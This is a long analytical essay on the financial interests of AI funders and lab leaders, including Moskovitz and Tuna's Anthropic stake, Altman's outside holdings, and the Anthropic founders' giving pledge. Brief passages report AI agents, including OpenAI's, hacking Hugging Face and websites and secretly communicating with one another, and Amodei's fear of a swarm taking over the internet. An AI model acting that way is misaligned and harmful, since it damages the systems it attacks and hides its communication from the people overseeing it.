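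Within weeks, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman questioned the bargain in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Hoffman calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was recognition as a safety project. Hoffman thought the sum was nominal for OpenAI, which seems wrong in hindsight because donors other than Musk gave it only a little over $90 million in all. The point about recognition is stronger, and critics later made the same complaint about Moskovitz's and Tallinn's support for Anthropic.

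The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky married Daniela and now works at Anthropic too, after roles at Open Philanthropy and on OpenAI's board (Fortune, 2025).

Disclosure lets readers allow for the possibility that friendship affected a judgement, but it doesn't show how much they should allow for it. Open Philanthropy had a plausible argument for approaching OpenAI, since it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the only organisations that clearly met its criteria. A funder with no friends at OpenAI might have made the same choice, though perhaps not on the same terms.

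### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021 and became a non-voting board observer. Tuna told Forbes that the investment came "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". Forbes estimated the couple's stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. If Forbes based that figure on Anthropic's $183 billion valuation from that autumn, the same shares would have been worth about $3.7 billion at the 2026 listing price, less any dilution since.

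Early in 2025 the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times that the couple did not want to profit personally from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit, according to *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), which reproduces much of the newspaper's story. Both reports of the transfer rest on what the couple and their spokesman said. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders can't look up its tax filings to see who controls it or how many shares it holds.

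If the transfer happened as described, it is stronger evidence than a pledge, because donors can't normally take back what they give to a charity. It was probably a small sacrifice for the couple, who already planned to give most of their money away. Some conflict of interest also remains, because the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic's share price rises, and people who run a charity can care about its budget as much as owners care about their wealth. Moskovitz also held the stake himself for about four years while funding work on AI policy.

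Even so, the grants would be a poor way to enrich him. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, about 70% of Forbes's November estimate of the Anthropic stake's value. To break even, the grants would have had to raise that value by about 70% in a year, and by then any gain belonged to a charity. A subtler influence is more plausible, since someone who has backed a company may come to trust its founders and favour their idea of what safety requires.

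Moskovitz had other business ties to AI. In 2023 he told analysts that Asana was "personally deeply connected to the AI labs that are leading the way", according to Newsio. Sam Altman had invested in Asana in 2016, the two companies shared a director, and in 2021 Moskovitz and Altman both invested in the fusion company Helion. Moskovitz used these connections to promote Asana the same year he signed the statement on extinction risk.

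When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A slowdown could cost the nonprofit a lot of money, so his statement conflicts with the investment's financial interests, as Tallinn's call for a moratorium does. Moskovitz personally had less to lose than Tallinn, because he had already given up any personal gain.

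### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar and already a critic of Anthropic's motives, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. She puts the total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source, and calls the result a top-down movement.

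The critics' best evidence is how few people are involved. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Three of the four held Anthropic shares at some point, Bankman-Fried through FTX, which invested $500 million. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn wanted on Anthropic's board, has long worked for Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he was one of two grantmakers who recommended $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tests and compares leading companies' models, including Anthropic's. A critic can fairly ask whether people this closely connected would notice their own bias, though none of this proves that anyone acted improperly.

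Press scrutiny had started earlier, in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying AI policy fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the story feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative disasters, and steer them towards rules that suited the leading companies. TIME's profile *Cari Tuna* notes the complaint that the couple's grants focus on the most extreme dangers, such as AI helping terrorists or going rogue.

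Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion, citing polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their politics, press, labour markets and recent growth, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. His point counts against Sacks's explanation, because a campaign about extinction would probably make people worry mainly about extinction.

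Adelstein also said that a serious risk doesn't become less serious because wealthy people believe in it. That is a reply to anyone who thinks the funding disproves the risk, but not to the narrower complaint that the public hears more about this risk than it would if the donors had different priorities. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and expects AI to bring large benefits as well as risks.

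### Grants to the companies' critics

The couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. Their stake in the company therefore probably did not create their concern about AI, though it could have affected which solutions they favoured.

Some recipients also investigate or criticise AI companies. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This example is a weak defence against the charge of favouring Anthropic, because the investigation embarrassed Anthropic's main rival. A better example is Transformer, a news outlet whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. Its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described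 Anthropic's "EA entanglements", including Karnofsky's marriage and job, and disclosed Transformer's funding in the same paragraph.

The AI safety field does not appear to act as a publicity arm for Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent safety figures openly breaking with the company before its listing. It reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The article doesn't say who funds these figures, so it is better evidence about the field in general than about Coefficient Giving's grantees.

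### Views that money buys and views that donors select

Most of this argument depends on whether the grants changed what people believe or went to people who already believed it. Counting opinions can't settle this. Suppose 1,000 people want to work on AI policy and 200 of them are mainly worried about extinction. Ordinary employers fill 50 posts without asking about this, so about 10 go to worried people. A donor then funds 50 more posts, all for people who are already worried. Of the 100 people now in the field, about 60 are mainly worried about extinction.

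Now suppose the donor hires at random too, but the 40 recruits who weren't worried learn to say that they are. Again, 60 of the field's 100 people say they are worried, but the public learns nothing about AI from the 40 converts' opinions. In the first case every opinion is sincere, but the worried make up 60% of the professionals and only 20% of those who wanted the work. A donor can therefore distort a debate without corrupting anyone, and Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is top-down could be partly true even if every grantee is honest.

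Other kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations.

| What to compare | If the money changed people's views | If the donor chose people who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients before and after their first grant | They become more worried | They were already worried |
| Applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding | A gap opens after the decision | Both groups stay about equally worried |
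| Recipients before and after they stop needing the money | Their worry fades | Their worry lasts |

The older grantees were probably selected for views they already held. MIRI, for example, was working on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI years before Open Philanthropy existed. Newer organisations are harder to judge because some exist only because of the donor. Coefficient Giving says part of its job is to help create groups that it thinks should exist. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to a new organisation called Resolution, and an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The second grant is openly meant to change what people work on, which may or may not change what they believe.

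The second comparison could be made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Open Philanthropy first funded with $250,000 in 2019. MATS now runs more than one cohort a year, each of around 100 people, and accepts 4–7% of applicants, so many must narrowly miss a place. Researchers could ask all applicants for their p(doom) before the decision and again two years later. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people apply to enter the field.

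Salaries are some evidence against the idea that researchers tell donors what they want to hear in order to make money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. A technical researcher who cared only about income would take the company job. The argument is weaker for policy fellows and writers, who have fewer high-paying alternatives. It will also weaken for researchers if the funder keeps encouraging grantees to raise salaries.

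The two explanations are hard to separate for the letter's author, Alexander Berger. He spent most of his career there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important, or as open to improvement, as his colleagues thought. He now takes the prospect of rapid AI progress much more seriously, and says that repeated measurements of AI's abilities changed his mind. He stayed sceptical for years, so working for Moskovitz and Tuna did not quickly convert him. But he changed his mind while working for them, and an outsider can't rule out that his colleagues' views also influenced him.

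Grantees may also avoid criticising a donor, or the donor's friends, without being asked to. The risk grows as one donor supplies more of a grantee's budget. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any organisation's funding, and that its other AI grantees depended on it more than OpenAI did. Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". A funder that drops people who disagree with it also discourages criticism, even if it believes it is judging only quality. Published lists of grants don't show who lost funding or why, so the best test of Coefficient Giving's independence from Anthropic would be a record of rejected and discontinued grants, with the reasons written down at the time.

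## Sam Altman: leading OpenAI without equity

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit partly to dispel the suspicion that they stood to profit from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same suspicion by saying he owned no shares in OpenAI. In 2023 senators and reporters mostly did not challenge that answer, but within three years investors, state attorneys general and Musk's lawyers had all found fault with it.

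### The 2015 warnings and the 2023 Senate hearing

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a conference that June, he said AI would probably bring about the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

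Between those two remarks, Altman emailed Musk the idea that became OpenAI. He argued that people almost certainly could not stop AI's development, so someone other than Google should get there first. He suggested that a nonprofit could own the technology while the staff received "startup-like compensation", and he promised to "aggressively support all regulation". This reasoning can lead a founder to build AI even while rating its danger very high.

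On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Fox News reported that he added, "I'm doing this because I love it." OpenAI's tax filing for that year listed his pay as about $76,000.

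This answered the obvious objection to a chief executive asking for regulation of his own industry. If Altman owned none of OpenAI, rules that favoured it would not seem to make him richer. A month later, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023), he told a conference that he had "enough money" but got other "selfish" benefits from the job, such as influence and an interesting life. He joked about taking a single share so that people would stop asking.

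Robison also quoted Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and the founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Graham offered two reasons why Altman might work on something that would not make him richer: he probably had enough money already, and "he likes power".

Altman had another reason to go without shares. OpenAI wanted most of its nonprofit board to be independent of the for-profit business, and he sat on that board. His lack of equity helped OpenAI meet this requirement, regardless of his views on extinction risk.

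### What "no equity" left out

Altman's statement was accurate about shares he held directly, but he also had an interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund and, at one time, a small one through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He later sold the Sequoia interest, according to News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims*. OpenAI said he made the investment before he worked there full-time.

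In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman why he had not told the Senate about the Y Combinator interest. Altman replied, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, that people understand what it means to be a passive investor in venture funds. Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was a sophisticated investor. In Altman's favour, he was not keeping the interest secret from the press, since Robison had reported it within weeks of the hearing. Altman called the interest "immaterial", but outsiders can't check that without a figure. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, even a 0.01% interest would be worth $85 million.

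Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and some of OpenAI's directors did not know. They found out after entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked one of them, Adam D'Angelo, about conflicts of interest, according to deposition testimony reported by Rude Vulture. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. It transferred control to someone else in 2024. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman made no money from the fund, but the directors still lacked information they needed to judge his independence.

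### Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners

Altman's largest known financial interests in AI's success are outside OpenAI. A court document showed that at the end of 2025 he held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table lists his main holdings.

| Company | Altman's holding | Dealings with OpenAI |
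|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | About $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future electricity |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit, social media | Over $600 million at its 2024 listing, sold by the end of 2025 | A $200 million data deal |

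The size of a deal is a poor measure of Altman's conflict of interest. If the Cerebras contract had doubled that company's value, he would have gained only $3.2 million. Helion matters much more because he owns about a third of it and it has no revenue yet. Its value depends on investors' expectations, which a contract with OpenAI could change.

Reuters reports that Altman told the court he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's directors in late 2022 and recommended it as a good deal. He says he then recused himself on both sides of the 2024 agreement. When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that definition, he could still suggest and recommend a deal. He also told the court that securing energy and computing power took up a huge share of his time at OpenAI,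 and he chaired Helion's board until March 2026.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. Its letter cited a press report that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's earlier valuation. At that price his holding would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, a gain of about $9 billion. A 1% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about as much.

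The same month, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. They argued that Altman's lack of equity left his interests only loosely tied to OpenAI's, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports.

Their argument is sound but limited. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, Altman's one-third stake in Helion would gain about $33 million, and he would lose almost nothing as an owner of OpenAI. A 7% stake in OpenAI would cost him only $7 million in the same case, so he would still gain about $26 million. Giving him shares would do less to fix the conflict than having him sell his Helion stake or keeping him out of such deals from the start.

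Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that OpenAI bought patents from Rain AI, another chip start-up Altman had backed, after an attempt to acquire the company failed. An investor who has backed hundreds of start-ups will inevitably end up dealing with some of them as suppliers. His defenders can also point out that he first invested in Helion in 2015, years before OpenAI needed power stations, although he put in most of the money, $375 million, in 2021.

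### Brockman's diary and Sutskever's memo

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a large political donor, did take equity. He told the court that his shares were worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He had planned to give the nonprofit $100,000 but never did.

Musk's lawyers confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry in which he had asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" One of the lawyers, Molo, asked whether he just happened to be $30 billion richer. Brockman replied that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He said he had received the equity in 2018, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would ever make money, and had not taken part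 in the board's vote on it.

Brockman's journal is better evidence of motive than the testimony because he didn't write it for a jury. It shows that he wanted to become a billionaire while the founders were deciding whether to create a for-profit company. It doesn't show what he thought the chance of extinction was, or that money mattered more to him than safety, since many people who believe in their work also wonder how rich it might make them.

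The trial also revealed that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages his personal wealth, then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk by email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Musk's lawyers argued that the gift had compromised Brockman's independence when he backed Altman on the for-profit. Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras and Helion. He said he had told colleagues about the Cerebras shares but not Musk, who was "sometimes hard to get a hold of".

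Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, mattered to the trial mainly because of a memo he wrote to the board in 2023. In it he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another, according to AP (2026). The board dismissed Altman that November, and Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Musk's lawyers used the memo to attack Altman's honesty. OpenAI's side relied on Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman after the dismissal and said he had found nothing that justified it.

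Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. That gave him a reason to protect the company, so his criticism of Altman is more credible than a rival's would be. His vote to dismiss Altman also put his own shares at risk, because most of the staff threatened to leave. But he changed sides within days, and his wish to save the company could have come from loyalty to his colleagues, fear for his shares, or both.

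Altman told the jury that he had donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit at the start and later given early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also argued that nothing else he could have done would have raised as much for a charity as the nonprofit's holding in OpenAI. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding about Altman's motives or Brockman's.

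### Talk of a grant, and a postponed listing

In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional company, news outlets reported that it might give Altman a 7% stake. He told staff that the figure was "ludicrous". Investors wanted him to have shares so that he would gain or lose with them. A person close to the talks told Fortune (2024) that Altman resisted and said people who did not understand the "intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster" shouldn't invest. A venture capitalist told Fortune that a founder in his position would typically still own 7% or more.

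In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a public mission. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, and Altman received no stake. Reuters reported in May 2026 that he still had no direct equity. At that year's $852 billion valuation, a 7% holding would have been worth about $60 billion.

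No public filing yet confirms that Altman holds no equity in OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to list its shares (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's documents before investors see them. If OpenAI goes ahead with the listing, its prospectus will have to list its executives' shareholdings and its dealings with companies they own.

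In September 2026, Altman cited safety as his reason for not listing OpenAI that year, and added that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Ma also notes a June report that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, mainly because of SpaceX's listing, after which the shares had jumped and quickly tumbled.

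Despite delaying its listing, OpenAI secured about $11 billion from private investors in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026). It had reportedly hoped to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. Brockman and other shareholders must wait longer for a public market in their shares, but Altman has no shares to sell, so he has less reason to hurry the listing and lost little from the delay.

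### Why giving up shares is a weak signal

How much Altman sacrificed by refusing OpenAI equity depends on how much he values extra money. The shares might have made him one of the richest people in the world, but Forbes put his wealth at about $4 billion in 2026, and refusing another $60 billion was a small sacrifice if it would hardly change his life. If he does want more money, Helion and his other investments give him the same kind of motive that OpenAI shares would have.

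Altman could also change his mind about taking equity. Refusing shares in 2019 or 2024 did not stop OpenAI's board from offering him some later, and investors have been asking it to. Musk's early gifts to OpenAI were smaller, but he could not get the money back.

Control is another reward that doesn't depend on shares. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, most employees said they would leave with him, and he returned within five days. Taylor told the court that the board rehired him because his departure would have effectively ended OpenAI. In messages shown at trial, Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should join the new board, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman responded that he had needed reassurance before returning and that the old board made the appointments. Whoever chose the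 new board, he had more power over the company than a 7% stake gives most founders.

Molo suggested that Altman cared as much about power as Musk did, and got Altman to confirm that around 2017 he had considered running for governor of California. In 2023, Altman had openly listed influence among the benefits of his job. Someone who wants to lead the company that builds AGI has a reason to move fast even without shares.

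Altman's lack of equity removes one possible motive, the wish to get rich directly from OpenAI, but an observer can infer almost nothing from it about how dangerous he thinks AI is. A chief executive might refuse shares to keep his judgement clear because he feared extinction, or to win regulators' trust and keep his board seat even though he thought the danger was imaginary.

### The Giving Pledge letter

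In May 2024 Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, joined the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, though the promise isn't legally binding. In their letter they thanked the people who had built the "scaffolding of society" that made their success possible. They said they intended to support technology that creates abundance, so that others could build the scaffolding higher.

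Altman's pledge letter did not mention AI risk. Moskovitz, who signed the same pledge, has spent heavily on AI safety, so signing it is little guide to which causes a donor will choose. Altman's stated purpose fits his belief that technology does more good than harm, but a few sentences of thanks are weak evidence of how he ranks the dangers. The pledge would matter much more if he accepted OpenAI shares, because keeping it would mean giving away at least half of their value too.

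### How his warnings changed as OpenAI grew

Altman has avoided estimating the danger of AI, so his view of it is easier to infer from what he has asked governments to do.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | Did not exist |
| May 2023 | AI needs a licensing agency, and reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Worth about $27 billion, with the best-known chatbot |
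| May 2025 | Badly designed rules must not slow America down | Worth about $300 billion |
| June 2026 | Congress should fund testing but not require approval before release | Worth $852 billion and preparing to list |
| September 2026 | Companies should slow down and admit outside evaluators | Listing postponed |

Some of the softening had begun by the 2023 hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 warning aloud and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman's answer was about jobs, and Marcus told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

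The 2025 hearing was about competition with China. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and other executives, who urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman told the senators that ill-considered rules could hold the country back, according to Fortune (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that in June 2026 he was still asking Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject compulsory approvals.

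When asked in September about an estimated 10% chance of extinction, Altman said he did not know how anyone could work out such a figure. But he said that whether it was 10%, 8% or 6%, companies "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026). When he endorsed Amodei's essay, he promised outside evaluators the same access as employees.

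One explanation is that the evidence changed. In 2015 nobody had built anything close to AGI, so Altman was reasoning about a hypothetical machine. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT without a catastrophe, and Chinese companies were catching up. Someone who sincerely feared extinction could conclude that releasing AI gradually was working and that strict American rules would only help China. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO As Altman Sounds Safety Alarm* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents, including OpenAI's, hacked websites and secretly communicated with one another. These incidents should have made anyone who follows the evidence more worried.

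The other explanation is that Altman's incentives changed. In 2015 he had no AI company to protect. In 2023 a licensing system might have held back OpenAI's smaller rivals. By 2025 OpenAI needed enormous investment, and the new administration in Washington disliked regulation. By September 2026 the public was alarmed, a former employee had accused OpenAI of recklessness, and its main rival was calling for a slowdown, so silence would have looked bad. Altman would have faced these pressures with or without shares, because he needed investors and political goodwill to keep running OpenAI.

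Regulatory capture fits Altman's position in 2023 better than his opposition to compulsory approvals in June 2026, since a leading company trying to shut out competitors might have welcomed such approvals. His opposition fits a company that wanted to release products quickly, but it also fits a sincere belief that officials could not judge the models well enough. Altman did ask Congress to pay for testing that would help officials learn to do so.

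## Anthropic's founders: warnings, a stock listing and a pledge

Altman responded to doubts about his motives by taking no shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, took shares in their new company and promised to give most of them away. They are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Within ten months in 2026, they announced that promise, issued some of their gravest warnings about AI and sold shares to the public.

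### From the January pledge to the November listing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the pledge public on 26 January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers. He wrote that all the founders had promised to donate 80% of "our wealth", and gave inequality as the reason. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and Fortune (2026) reported his observation that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age. The pledge is therefore evidence of Amodei's views on the distribution of wealth, and an observer can learn little from it about his p(doom).

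In February Anthropic revised its safety policy. According to Daily Sabah, one column of the new version lists what the company will unilaterally refuse to do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not give up alone.

On 1 June Anthropic confidentially sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a draft application to list its shares. In the same fortnight, Stan reported, it published *When AI builds itself*, a paper about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending work on the most advanced AI, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon.

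Amodei (2026) went further in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he was alarmed by the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

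Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. The other two, agreed limits on pace and negotiations with China, depended on rivals and governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States.

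Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *Voluntary, revocable* that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. Within a week they had fallen below $83.

### What 80% comes to

The Associated Press valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, in a report carried by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. If that is 80% of their holdings, their holdings total $140 billion, or about $20 billion each. Each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

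The share counts in the prospectus support these figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, some shares over which he has only voting power. A month before the listing, Sataua (2026) used the last private share price to value the same pledge at $79.4 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The extra $33 billion came from investors' enthusiasm. Every $1 change in the share price now changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion.

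Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million on 20 November. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, puts total sales by all seven founders at $1.96 billion, an average of $280 million each. Tangermann called the sales telling but wrote that the founders' motives were impossible to determine.

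The founders sold to the underwriters at the $83 offer price, which Anthropic had fixed before trading began, so the later fall in the share price can't have prompted the sales. Each sold about 1.4% of their holding, equal to 7% of the $4 billion they would keep under the pledge. Someone with $20 billion in a single company has reason to sell that much to diversify, whatever they think of AI.

The size of the sacrifice the pledge would involve depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to the founders. Suppose a founder has $20 billion and spends 4% of it a year. Giving away 80% would cut that spending from $800 million to $160 million. With logarithmic utility, the loss would feel the same as a cut from $40,000 to $8,000 does to an average American. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it would feel like that American losing $8 a year. Tax also reduces the sacrifice. If a founder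 sold the shares, federal and Californian taxes would take roughly 37% of the gain. A gift to charity avoids those taxes, so giving away $16 billion of shares means giving up about $10 billion of spending money.

Fear of extinction would make the pledge even cheaper. A founder who saw a 50% chance that nobody would survive to enjoy the money would give up half as much, in expectation, as one who saw no danger, though both could sign the same pledge.

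### Who controls the money and the votes

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Amodei wrote in January of the founders' wealth, while the prospectus refers to "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic". The difference is small for a founder who owns little else, but it leaves unclear whether the $280 million that each founder has already received counts towards the total.

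Three other channels for giving don't depend on the founders' personal promise. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have pledged shares to charity through a company programme. Anthropic matches longer-serving staff three to one and newer staff one to one. It has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October, holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. It may make grants to nonprofits or directly pay people who lose out from AI.

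The table values each channel at $83 a share. The employee and matching figures are adapted from TechCrunch's estimates, which UA.News and Canelakes reported using a price of $95 a share.

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | What has happened so far | Who chooses where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Nothing binding | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Most staff can't transfer most of their shares until spring 2027 | Each employee |
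| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved shares | Employees, through the gifts it matches |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The shares sit in a company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to publish in full |

If all of it arrived, charities would receive $248 billion, about 40% of what Americans gave to every cause in 2025.

Of the four, Anthropic's match looks most like a costly signal, because it creates obligations to other people. The founders own about 9% of the company, so if Anthropic gives away all the shares in the match and the fund, they will bear about 9% of the cost. That is roughly $1.5 billion each, more than five times what each raised by selling. The fund is weaker evidence for now, because Anthropic owns it outright and so still owns the shares, although it has ruled out using them for political donations or lobbying,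 according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

The match also lowers the cost of giving for employees. When a long-serving employee gives up $1, charity receives $4, so someone who values a charity's dollar only a quarter as much as their own would still take part. The programme will probably raise much more money than ordinary giving would, but each dollar is weaker evidence about the donors.

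Donors also still direct the money they give. The founders could use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, and take a tax deduction years before any working charity receives a grant. They could then decide which researchers, campaigners and institutions grow. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research. If some of it reached the groups that inspect Anthropic's models, those groups would come to depend on the company's owners.

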